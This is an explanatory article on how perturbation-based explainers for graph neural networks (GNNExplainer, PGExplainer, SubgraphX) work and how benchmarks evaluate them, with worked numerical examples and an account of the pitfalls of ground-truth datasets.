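# Benchmarks of perturbation-based explainers for graph neural networks: what has been tested and what has not

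## What a graph explainer produces and how the methods are grouped

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the vectors of its neighbours. Chemists use GNNs to predict whether a molecule is toxic, and other uses include fraud detection, recommendation and sorting the papers in a citation network by topic. Like other deep networks, a GNN outputs a prediction without an explanation. An explainer is a method that marks the edges, nodes or features that a trained GNN's prediction depends on.

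*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) presented the first general method of this kind. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, and SubgraphX appeared in 2021. All three methods are perturbation-based, meaning they alter or mask parts of the input and observe the output. Many more explainers now exist, and benchmarks compare them by running several on the same trained networks and graphs. The main benchmark suites date from 2022 to 2024.

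### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that might encode an atom's element or the words in a paper. Programs usually store the edges in an adjacency matrix, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and the features in a second matrix with one row per node.

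A GNN works in layers, and Ying and colleagues break each layer into three steps, together called message passing. Here h(v, l) is the vector of node v after layer l, and h(v, 0) is the node's features.

1. For each edge, the layer computes a message from the current vectors of the two nodes: m(u, v) = MSG(h(u, l − 1), h(v, l − 1)).
2. Each node v combines the messages from all its neighbours into one vector, M(v) = AGG{m(u, v)}, where AGG is typically a sum, a mean or a maximum.
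3. The node's new vector follows from its old one and the combined message: h(v, l) = UPDATE(M(v), h(v, l − 1)).

Architectures differ mainly in how they combine a node's neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each neighbour by the degrees (numbers of edges) of the node and that neighbour. A graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the neighbours without weighting them and passes the sum through a small neural network. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) tested explainers on eight such architectures in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, because most earlier comparisons had used only one.

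After one layer, a node's vector depends on the node and its direct neighbours. In the second layer, the neighbours' vectors already contain information from their own neighbours, so each added layer extends the reach by one edge. In a network of L layers, a node's vector therefore depends only on its L-hop neighbourhood, which is everything within L edges of the node. Ying and colleagues call this the computation graph, and *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) calls it the inference subgraph. An explainer of a node's class needs to search only this part of the graph.

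Under the layer-by-layer definition in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025), an edge between two nodes that are both exactly L hops from the target carries no message that reaches the target within L layers. In a GCN, such an edge can still affect the output indirectly, through the node degrees used to weight messages.

After the last layer, the steps depend on the task. In node classification, a small neural network reads each node's final vector separately and outputs a class for that node. In graph classification, the model first combines all the node vectors into one, again by a sum, mean or maximum, and then outputs a single class for the whole graph. An explanation in graph classification can include any edge of the graph. In node classification, each explanation is for one target node, and Luo and colleagues point out that an edge can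 be important for one node's class and irrelevant to another's.

### An example with ten edges

An example graph has ten edges, numbered 1 to 10. Edges 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and edges 4 to 10 form a chain attached to one of its corners. The task is graph classification, where the class is positive if the triangle is present and negative otherwise.

The example needs informative node features. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) proved that message-passing networks cannot in general count triangles, or any other connected pattern of three or more nodes, as induced subgraphs (sets of nodes taken with all the edges between them). In both a ring of six identical nodes and a pair of separate triangles made of the same nodes, every node has two neighbours identical to itself, so every node ends up with the same vector and the network cannot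 tell the two graphs apart. Suppose instead that the three corners of the triangle have three different types, each found nowhere else in the graph, like three different elements in a molecule. One layer is then enough for a corner's vector to reflect that both other corners are next to it, and a GNN can learn the task.

### Masks and subgraphs

Most explainers return a mask, a set of importance weights on edges, nodes or features. A soft mask has weights between 0 and 1, while a hard mask has only 0s and 1s and so picks out a subgraph. For the ten-edge graph, an explainer might give edges 1, 2 and 3 the weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, edge 4 a weight of 0.4, and the remaining edges 0.1 or less. Keeping only the edges weighted above 0.5 leaves the triangle, while keeping the four highest-scoring edges leaves the triangle and edge 4. The final subgraph therefore depends partly on the rule used to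 cut the mask. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) warned in *BAGEL*, an early benchmark, that comparing soft with hard masks requires a common protocol.

Soft and hard masks each have drawbacks. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) argues that people find soft masks hard to interpret and prefer hard ones. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a technical problem with soft masks called "introduced evidence". An edge with weight 0.4 is neither present nor absent, and feeding it to the network may add meaning or noise that the original graph did not have. Hard masks avoid this, but gradient descent cannot directly optimise a choice between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer accepts soft masks, PGExplainer uses a close approximation to hard masks during training, and SubgraphX searches among subgraphs.

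### What kind of explanation

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX are post-hoc methods, which means they explain a model after it has been trained and leave it unchanged. The alternative is a self-interpretable model, in which one module extracts a subgraph and another predicts the class from it, with both trained together. According to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023), making a model interpretable in this way often reduces its accuracy.

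An instance-level explanation covers one prediction on one input. In the example, the explanation is that edges 1, 2 and 3 made this graph positive. A model-level explanation describes what the network responds to in general. XGNN, the earliest model-level method for GNNs, trains a generator that builds a graph edge by edge to maximise the score of a chosen class. In the example, it should produce a triangle with the three corner types. Yuan and colleagues caution that the generated pattern may not exist in any real graph.

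Explanations also divide into factual and counterfactual. Let Φ(G) be the class that the network Φ assigns to graph G. Kosan and colleagues define the two as optimisation problems:

- A factual explanation is the smallest subgraph S of G for which Φ(S) = Φ(G). It is enough by itself to yield the original prediction.
- A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that turns G into a graph G* for which Φ(G*) ≠ Φ(G).

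If the network has learned the rule, the factual explanation of the ten-edge graph is the whole triangle. The counterfactual explanation is the removal of a single edge, and edges 1, 2 and 3 are equally good choices because deleting any of them breaks the triangle. Two counterfactual explainers can therefore both be right and have no edge in common.

Negative graphs are harder to explain. Removing edge 3 leaves a negative graph with nine edges. Almost any fragment of it is also negative, so a factual explanation can't single one out. No deletion makes the graph positive either, so the only useful counterfactual is to add edge 3 back. This is a problem for the earlier counterfactual explainers, which mostly work by deletion. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compares newer methods, such as D4Explainer and RSGG-CE,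 that also add edges. A counterfactual can also rearrange a graph. In an example from *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022), removing atoms from the antibiotic cephalexin and re-forming hexagonal connections into pentagons yields amoxicillin, a drug known for faster treatment.

Counterfactuals can also be model-level, but few methods produce this kind. *GCFX* (2026) names GCFExplainer as the only earlier method, while Villia and colleagues also list GlobalGCE.

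Either problem can be solved exactly only for tiny graphs. A graph with M edges has 2^M possible edge subsets, which is 1,024 for the ten-edge example and about 10^30 for a graph with a hundred edges. Explainers therefore approximate, in one of two ways. A transductive explainer is fitted separately to each input. GNNExplainer, for example, fits a thousand masks to explain a thousand graphs. An inductive explainer trains once on a collection of inputs and can then explain unseen ones. Luo and colleagues designed PGExplainer this way because refitting for every instance was too slow when many predictions needed explaining.

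The explainers in GNNX-Bench, which Kosan and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, show how these distinctions combine.

| Explainer | Explanation | Fitting | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Factual | Transductive | Node and graph classification |
| PGExplainer | Factual | Inductive | Node and graph classification |
| SubgraphX | Factual | Transductive | Graph classification |
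| TAGExplainer | Factual | Inductive | Node and graph classification |
| GEM | Factual | Inductive | Node and graph classification |
| CF² | Either, set by a parameter | Transductive | Node and graph classification |
| RCExplainer | Either, set by a parameter | Inductive | Node and graph classification |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Counterfactual | Transductive | Node classification |
| CLEAR | Counterfactual | Inductive | Node and graph classification |

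The entry for SubgraphX follows Kosan and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues list it for node classification as well.

### Four families of methods

Surveys commonly sort instance-level explainers by how they arrive at their importance scores.

Gradient methods measure how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly, and treat a large change as a sign that the input is important. Sensitivity Analysis, one of the earliest, scores each input by the squared gradient of the output with respect to that input.

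Decomposition methods divide the output score backwards, layer by layer, until each part of the input has a share. GNN-LRP assigns these shares to walks, the sequences of edges along which messages travel.

Perturbation methods alter or mask parts of the input and measure each part's importance by how the output changes. GNNExplainer, for instance, adjusts a soft mask to keep as little of the graph as possible while preserving the original prediction.

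Surrogate methods collect the network's predictions on many slightly altered versions of an input and fit a simpler, readable model to them. PGM-Explainer, for example, randomly perturbs node features and fits a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which nodes the prediction depends on and with what probability.

Papers differ in how they group some explainers. The paper by He and colleagues places SubgraphX in a separate, search-based family. Kosan and colleagues class GEM as perturbation-based, while Kakkad and colleagues class it as generation-based. CAM, which scores nodes from their final vectors, is a gradient or feature method in one survey and a decomposition method in another. The names of the explainers are therefore a better guide to what a benchmark covers than the family labels.

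There is also a mathematical reason not to treat perturbation and gradient methods as strictly separate. He et al. analysed how GNNExplainer treats a single edge in a two-class network, ignoring the extra terms that keep masks small. The best mask value is 1 if the predicted class's score rises throughout as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score falls throughout. One of these conditions held surprisingly often in their experiments, and when it does, GNNExplainer, the leading perturbation method, does little more than follow the sign of a gradient.

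### Why quality must be inferred

Nobody can see directly which edges mattered to a network's prediction, because every edge within reach feeds a message into the calculation and the trained weights do not show which ones were important. A benchmark must therefore measure the quality of an explanation indirectly, using either a known answer or the network's behaviour.

For the ten-edge graph, the known answer is the triangle formed by edges 1, 2 and 3, which determines the label. But the network may have learned to predict the label from something else. Suppose that in the training data edge 3 is present whenever edges 1 and 2 are. A network that relies on edges 1 and 2 alone then classifies every training graph correctly. An explainer that returns just those two edges describes the network accurately but gets a lower score because it omits edge 3.

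This problem occurs in a popular test dataset where the official answer is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) list this redundancy among the pitfalls of older datasets in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, which introduced the GraphXAI suite. The other pitfalls they list are networks that predict too poorly to have learned the intended pattern and answers so easy that a random guess can recover them. They generated better graphs with known answers to address these problems.

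Behavioural tests do not require a known correct explanation. The benchmarker deletes the marked edges, or keeps only those, and runs the network again. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that an explanation should reflect what the model does, regardless of what humans think the right pattern is. The drawback is that the altered graph may be unlike any in the network's training data. If the benchmarker keeps only edges 1, 2 and 3, a network trained on ten-edge graphs has to classify a triangle. If its prediction changes, the explainer may have missed an edge that mattered, or the change may be due only to the graph being much smaller than those the network was trained on.

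## How GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX compute an explanation

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer multiply the edges by weights and adjust the weights by gradient descent. SubgraphX blanks out nodes and searches among the connected subgraphs that remain. Several choices that affect benchmark scores, such as the starting values and the rule for reducing a mask to a subgraph, appear only in the appendices or the software.

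### GNNExplainer: one mask for one prediction

Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the class that the network assigns, treated as a random variable, and let S be a candidate subgraph with node features X_S. The aim is to find the S that maximises

MI(Y, (S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = S, X = X_S).

H is entropy, which is 0 when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally probable. The network no longer changes, so H(Y) is a constant. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy:

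H(Y | S) = −Σ P(c | S) log P(c | S), summed over the classes c.

Here P(c | S) is the probability that the network gives class c when S is its only input. In a two-class network, a subgraph that yields probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a conditional entropy of 0.20, and one that yields 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.67, so the first scores better. But the entropy does not depend on which class gets the 0.95, so a subgraph that makes the network confidently predict the opposite class scores just as well.

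When users want to know why the network predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues replace the conditional entropy with the cross-entropy −log P(ŷ | S), where ŷ is the predicted class. The loss is now 0.05 for a fragment from which the network predicts ŷ with probability 0.95, and 3.00 if that probability is 0.05.

GNNExplainer stores its soft mask as a matrix M with one adjustable number per edge and passes each number through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The quantity to minimise becomes

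−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M), X),

where A is the adjacency matrix and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

To justify this step, GNNExplainer treats each weight as the probability that its edge belongs to the explanation, independently of the others. Ideally, it would average the loss over many random subgraphs drawn with these probabilities, but it computes the loss once, on the average graph, which is the soft mask itself. Ying and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to claim that this loss is an upper bound on the average loss, assuming that the loss is convex. For a convex function, the inequality gives a lower bound, and they acknowledge that a neural network's loss is not convex. The support for this step therefore comes from their experiments, in which minimising this loss with added penalties often led to good explanations.

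### What the penalties do

Without penalties, a mask that keeps every edge would do well. GNNExplainer therefore adds a size penalty, the sum of the weights, and an entropy penalty, −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) for each weight m. The entropy penalty is 0 when m is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, the implementation in a widely used software library, multiplies the sum of the edge weights by 0.005 and the mean entropy by 1.0. Take the ten-edge graph with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the triangle, 0.4 on edge 4 and 0.1 on each of the other six edges. Suppose the network gives the positive class a probability of 0.8 on this masked graph. The loss then has three parts:

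- prediction: −log 0.8 = 0.22
- size: 0.005 × 3.4 = 0.02
- entropy: 1.0 × 0.41 = 0.41

The size penalty has little effect here. On a graph of a thousand edges with similar weights, the penalty would be about 1.7 and the entropy term would still be about 0.4, because the library sums the edge weights but averages their entropies. The same default settings therefore favour compact explanations much more strongly on large graphs than on small ones. The library's documentation advises users to adjust the weight of the size penalty to the average node degree of their dataset.

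Ying and colleagues also list a penalty with a weight of 0.5. It is based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and node degrees. PyTorch Geometric does not include this penalty.

### The random start

Both the original and the library version fit the mask with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. Ying and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and 100 to 300 steps, while PyTorch Geometric defaults to 0.01 and 100 steps. The library draws the starting values for the edges from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/N), where N is the number of nodes. The ten-edge graph has ten nodes, so the standard deviation is 0.45 and about two thirds of the edges start with weights between 0.39 and 0.61.

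The mask's random starting values can still affect it at the end of the fitting. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so each number in the mask moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.01, it can move by about 1 over 100 steps, so an edge that starts with a weight of 0.5 ends between about 0.27 and 0.73. If the loss favours two edges throughout, both rise by about the same amount, and they largely keep the order the random draw gave them. This is probably common, given the earlier finding by He and colleagues that the mask often just follows the sign of a gradient.

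The entropy penalty adds to the effect by pushing weights above 0.5 up and weights below 0.5 down, so if an edge matters little to the prediction, its weight tends to move further toward whichever side of 0.5 it started on.

### Node features

GNNExplainer can also mark node features, using a second mask F that has one weight per feature, shared by all nodes in the explanation. Multiplying the features by F would fail for an important feature whose value is 0. For example, if a feature records an atom's electric charge, its value for a neutral atom is already 0, so multiplying it by F changes nothing, even if the network's prediction depends on the atom being neutral.

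Ying and colleagues solve this by filling the gap with a random value from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F,

where Z is a draw from the feature values that occur in the dataset. Where F is 1, the true value stays, and where F is 0, the random one takes its place. If the network relies on the atom being neutral, a random charge will now sometimes change the prediction. In their experiments they allowed at most five features in an explanation.

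PyTorch Geometric leaves out the random draw and multiplies the features by the mask, which brings back the problem with zeros. It also offers two other feature masks, one with a single weight per node and one with a separate weight for each feature of each node. The Deep Graph Library (DGL) uses the shared mask and has the same default penalty weights as PyTorch Geometric. Feature explanations published under the name GNNExplainer may therefore come from different procedures.

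### From soft mask to subgraph

After fitting the soft mask, Ying and colleagues cut it down to a subgraph. They use the highest threshold that still leaves a connected piece of at least a chosen size. They then keep the piece that contains the target node in node classification, or the largest piece in graph classification. On synthetic datasets they set the required size to that of the known answer, which a user with a real problem would not have. On real datasets they set it to 10.

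Requiring a connected explanation can give the right answer even when the mask is faulty. Suppose edge 9, far out on the chain of the ten-edge graph, gets a weight of 0.75, edge 3 gets only 0.7, and the required size is three edges. Keeping the top three edges gives 1, 2 and 9. The rule of Ying and colleagues lowers the threshold to 0.7 and keeps the largest connected piece, which is the correct set of edges 1, 2 and 3. The library's GNNExplainer returns the soft mask, so whoever runs a benchmark has to choose how to select edges from it.

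Ying and colleagues argue that explanations in node classification tend to be connected even without a rule requiring it, because an edge with no path to the target node cannot affect that node's predicted class. This argument does not hold for graph classification, where the network combines the vectors of all nodes.

The amount of computation GNNExplainer needs depends on the number of edges and steps, since every step runs the network forwards and backwards over the whole computation graph. It starts from scratch for each input. To explain a whole class of nodes, Ying and colleagues fit a mask for each node, choose one node near the average of the class as a reference, align the other explanations with it and take the median. Aligning graphs is difficult, and they call it an open problem. They tried the procedure on sets of ten explanations.

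### PGExplainer: a small network that scores edges

PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, keeps the mutual-information objective but trains one small neural network on many inputs at once to produce the edge weights for any graph. They object that GNNExplainer chooses a reference node and performs the alignment separately from fitting the masks, so it doesn't optimise these steps together.

The starting point is a Gilbert random graph, in which each edge of the original graph is present or absent independently of the others. If θ_ij is the probability of the edge between nodes i and j, the probability of a particular subgraph is the product of θ_ij over the edges it includes and 1 − θ_ij over those it leaves out. For the ten-edge graph, ten probabilities define a distribution over all 1,024 edge subsets. But because the edges are independent, no set of probabilities can represent "one pattern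 or the other, but not both" when either pattern is enough for the prediction.

The small network has one hidden layer of 64 units. It takes the final GNN vectors of an edge's two end nodes, z_i and z_j, and returns a score:

- in graph classification, ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j])
- in node classification, ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j; z_v]), where v is the target node

MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the small network, and the square brackets mean that the vectors are joined end to end. Including z_v lets the same edge score high for one target and low for another. The edge's probability is θ_ij = σ(ω_ij). With vectors of 20 numbers, as in the original experiments, the graph-classification version has about 2,700 adjustable weights, regardless of the size of the graphs. GNNExplainer needs more weights as the number of edges grows.

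PGExplainer's scores depend only on the node vectors, so it gives the same score to edges whose end nodes have the same vectors. In the earlier ring of six identical nodes, every edge therefore gets the same score. GNNExplainer has a separate number for each edge, so it could in principle mark only some edges of the ring.

### Sampling with a temperature

Training requires random subgraphs, but gradient descent cannot pass through a draw that comes out as exactly 0 or 1. Luo and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute, the binary concrete distribution. For each edge they draw a number ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

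ê_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ).

All the randomness is now in ε, so the gradient with respect to ω_ij is well defined. This is called the reparameterisation trick. The temperature τ controls how close ê_ij is to 0 or 1. As τ approaches 0, ê_ij becomes a binary variable that equals 1 with probability θ_ij.

An edge with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88. The table gives its sampled weight for two values of ε.

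| Draw | τ = 5 | τ = 2 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.64 | above 0.999 |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |

Luo and colleagues started training at a temperature of 5.0 and lowered it to 2.0. They found that fairly high temperatures work well in practice and warned that low ones can hinder training. But masks are soft at these temperatures, and even at 2.0, about 98% of the draws for an edge with a score of 0 lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, describe PGExplainer's masks as approximately discrete, as is usual, and credit them with easing the problem of introduced evidence. That description fits low temperatures much better than the published settings.

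### Training PGExplainer and using it

Training goes as follows:

1. Run the trained GNN on each training input and store its node vectors and its prediction.
2. Compute a score for every edge with the small network.
3. Draw several masks per input with the sampling formula and run the GNN on each masked graph.
4. Measure the cross-entropy between the original predictions and the new ones, add the penalties, and sum over all inputs.
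5. Adjust the small network by gradient descent, leaving the GNN as it is, and return to step 2.

Luo and colleagues repeated the loop for 30 epochs (passes over the training inputs) with a learning rate of 0.003, a size weight of 0.05 and an entropy weight of 1.0. They also varied the two penalties on synthetic datasets. PGExplainer performed competitively without either penalty on every dataset except BA-Community, a graph made of two communities with planted house-shaped patterns, where the entropy penalty mattered.

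They also proposed two optional penalties, which they left out of their main comparison. A budget penalty, max(0, Σ ê_ij − B), applies only when the total weight exceeds a budget B. A connectivity penalty is the cross-entropy between the weights of two edges that share a node. This penalty is 0.33 if both weights are 0.9 but 2.08 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, so it favours keeping or dropping neighbouring edges together. In a test on a graph with added noise edges, it tended to make the explanation connected.

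DGL's code instead uses one number as both the budget and the penalty weight, so raising the budget from 10 to 20 edges also doubles the penalty for every edge above the budget. A benchmark that reports only "PGExplainer with a size penalty" omits information readers need to reproduce the result.

To explain a new graph, PGExplainer runs the GNN once to get the node vectors, then runs the small network once per edge to score it. The user keeps the highest-scoring edges. A trained PGExplainer makes no random draws at this stage, so it always gives the same answer for the same input. The randomness comes from training, through the small network's starting weights, the draws of ε and the choice of training inputs. Luo and colleagues give the time to explain a new graph as O(|E|), proportional to the number of edges, compared with O(T|E|) for GNNExplainer with T steps. These figures exclude the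 time needed to train PGExplainer, so it saves time overall only if there are enough predictions to explain.

PGExplainer does not explain node features. Luo and colleagues left them out because existing methods for selecting features in ordinary neural networks would also apply to graph neural networks.

### SubgraphX: a search among connected subgraphs

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues against scoring edges one at a time, because the highest-scoring edges may not be connected and the importance of a subgraph can't be inferred from the importance of its parts. SubgraphX therefore scores whole connected subgraphs. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs, not its gradients or node vectors.

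SubgraphX finds candidate subgraphs by Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the search tree is the whole graph or, in node classification, the target node's computation graph. Each branch removes one node and its edges, and if this disconnects the remaining graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest connected piece. A path ends when the subgraph reaches a size limit set by the user. After 20 paths, SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring subgraph among their endpoints.

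At each point of a path, SubgraphX chooses the removal a with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ R(a) √(ΣC) / (1 + C(a)).

R(a) is the score of the subgraph that remains after the removal. C(a) is the number of earlier search paths that included this removal, ΣC is the sum of these counts over all removals possible at this point, and Q(a) is the average score of the subgraphs where those paths ended. The constant λ, which Yuan and colleagues set to 5 or 10, controls how much the search explores.

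Suppose λ is 5 and the search must choose between two removals. It has already chosen the first removal three times, with R = 0.30 and Q = 0.28, and has never chosen the second, which has R = 0.25. The first removal's total is 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.93 and the second's is 0 + 2.17 = 2.17, so the search tries the second. If the second removal leads to endpoints that score only 0.10, the search returns to the first after trying the second twice.

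On the first visit to any point in the tree, however, all the counts are 0, so both parts of the formula are 0 for every removal and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. With only 20 paths, most points far down the tree get a single visit, so much of each path may depend on the order in which the program lists the nodes.

Yuan and colleagues considered at most 12 node removals at each step of the search, and compared starting with the nodes that have the fewest edges to starting with those that have the most. Starting with the most connected nodes was faster but gave weaker explanations. The ten-edge graph illustrates a possible reason. The triangle corner attached to the chain has the most edges, and removing it separates the other two corners from the chain's seven nodes. SubgraphX then keeps the chain because it is the larger piece, so the triangle is lost for the rest of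 that search path. Removing nodes from the far end of the chain first keeps the triangle intact.

### A Shapley value worked out

SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team fairly among its players. Here the winnings are the network's probability for the predicted class. The candidate subgraph counts as one player, and every other node is a player of its own. Let P be the set of players, g the candidate and f(K) the network's output when only the players in K are present. The Shapley value is

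φ(g) = Σ |K|! (|P| − |K| − 1)! / |P|! × [f(K ∪ {g}) − f(K)],

summed over all groups K of the other players. The bracket is what the candidate adds to a group, and the factor in front is the probability that exactly this group precedes the candidate when the players arrive in random order.

In the ten-edge graph, let A, B and C be the corners of the triangle, with the chain attached to A, and let D be the first node of the chain. The candidate is the pair A and B, which counts as one player, so with C and D there are three players. The outputs below are invented for illustration.

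| Players already present | Output without A and B | Output with A and B | Difference | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1/6 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1/6 |
| C and D | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value of the pair is 0.02 + 0.14 + 0.01 + 0.28 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.39 for C and 0 for D, which never changes the output. The three values add up to 0.84, the difference between the output with all nodes present and with none.

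Yuan and colleagues chose this score because feeding the subgraph to the network by itself misses interactions. The network outputs only 0.16 for the pair alone, although the pair supplies two of the three corners that the network needs. The complete triangle, treated as one player with D as the only other, scores 0.84, which is higher than the pair's score.

Adding D and the next node of the chain to the triangle leaves the score at about 0.84, because the extra nodes contribute nothing and the Shapley value does not penalize larger subgraphs. With a limit of five nodes, the search usually stops at five, so the user's limit largely determines the size of the explanation.

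### Shortcuts in the calculation

The number of groups doubles with each additional player, so 20 other nodes give about a million groups. To reduce the work, Yuan and colleagues count only nodes within L hops of the candidate as players, where L is the number of GNN layers (in a one-layer network, the players would be exactly the three in the example above). They also replace the full sum with an average over 100 randomly sampled groups.

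SubgraphX treats every node more than L hops from the candidate subgraph as absent throughout, because messages travel at most L hops. This limit is not exact in graph classification. The network combines the vectors of all nodes at the end, so a more distant node can still influence how much the candidate matters.

Sampling introduces an error that a user can estimate. In the example, the pair adds either 0.06 or 0.84 to a group, with equal probability. An average over 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.04, so two runs could easily put the pair at 0.41 and 0.49 and rank it differently relative to another subgraph with a similar score. The average approaches the Shapley value only if the groups are sampled with the right frequencies. One way to ensure this is to shuffle the players and take those that come before the candidate.

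SubgraphX removes a node by setting its features to zero and leaving its edges in place. Yuan and colleagues preferred this to deleting the node because graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. The removal is incomplete in a network with two or more layers, because the node can still pass messages between its neighbours. In node classification, the target node always keeps its features.

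SubgraphX runs the network 200 times to compute each score, twice for each sampled group. On a graph of 25 nodes with a limit of five nodes, one search path requires up to 219 scores, or 43,800 runs. Twenty paths require up to 876,000 runs unless the program reuses earlier scores. GNNExplainer needs a few hundred forward and backward runs for the same graph. Measured times depend on the hardware and on how much the implementation reuses.

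SubgraphX returns a set of nodes with all the edges between them, so it cannot leave out an edge between two selected nodes. For the shortcut described earlier, the right answer is edges 1 and 2 of the triangle, but those edges involve all three corners, so SubgraphX also includes edge 3. It does not explain node features. To compare it with the edge-based methods, Yuan and colleagues converted edge masks into node masks by taking every node that touches an important edge.

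### The three methods compared

Kosan and colleagues attribute differences between seeds to the explainers' non-convex losses, where different starting points lead to different solutions. This explanation fits GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but SubgraphX does not minimise a loss. Its results vary with the groups it samples, so drawing more samples should make them more consistent. Running GNNExplainer for more steps from a single start would not necessarily make its results more consistent.

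| Property | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fits one weight per edge to a single input | Trains a small network to score edges on many inputs | Searches connected subgraphs and scores them by Shapley value |
| Needs from the GNN | Gradients | Gradients in training, node vectors always | Outputs only |
| Result | Soft edge mask, cut to a subgraph afterwards | Edge scores, cut to a subgraph afterwards | Connected set of nodes with all edges between them |
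| Explains node features | Yes | No | No |
| Where randomness enters | Starting mask; replacement feature values in the original version | Starting weights, sampled masks and choice of inputs, all in training | Sampled groups in the Shapley value |
| Settings to choose | Learning rate, steps, penalty weights, type of feature mask, cut | Learning rate, epochs, temperatures, penalty weights, training inputs, cut | Size limit, number of paths, λ, number and order of removals, number of samples |
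| What drives the cost | Edges × steps, again for every input | Training once, then one pass over the edges per input | Paths × removals × samples, again for every input |

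## Scoring explanations against a known answer

A benchmark can check an explainer directly when the part of the graph that determines the label, called the ground-truth explanation, is already known. In artificial graphs, the benchmark's designers plant a small pattern, or motif, and derive the labels from it. In molecules, the ground truth sometimes comes from chemistry, such as the groups of atoms that make a compound mutagenic.

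### Houses, cycles and grids

Ying and colleagues introduced the best-known artificial datasets together with GNNExplainer. BA-Shapes starts from a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which a few nodes have many edges. Eighty five-node houses are attached to randomly chosen nodes, and some extra random edges add noise. The network must classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. For a node in a house, the known answer is the whole house, which has six edges. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to an eight-level binary tree, and Tree-Grid uses grids instead of rings. In both, the network must distinguish nodes in these attached motifs from nodes in the tree. Luo and colleagues introduced BA-2Motifs for graph classification. Each of its graphs contains either a house or a five-node ring.

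Researchers still use this kind of test. In 2026, Villia and colleagues measured how closely the edits made by counterfactual explainers cluster around the motifs in BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, and found only moderate scores. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) compares GNNExplainer's node rankings with planted motifs in two newer datasets.

Many papers score the ranking by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When motif edges are rare, AUROC can be high even if the top-ranked edges are wrong. For example, if there are six motif edges and 1,000 others, and 12 of the others rank above all six, the AUROC is 0.988 but the top six edges are all wrong. *Demystifying Graph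 Neural Network Explanations* measured an AUROC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer on the shoulder nodes of BA-Shapes, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are right, was 0.51.

### The pitfalls Faber and colleagues found

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that scoring explanations against a known answer can mislead even when the labels are correct. Agarwal and colleagues designed GraphXAI to avoid three pitfalls: several valid answers, networks too weak to have learned the intended pattern, and answers that a trivial method can recover.

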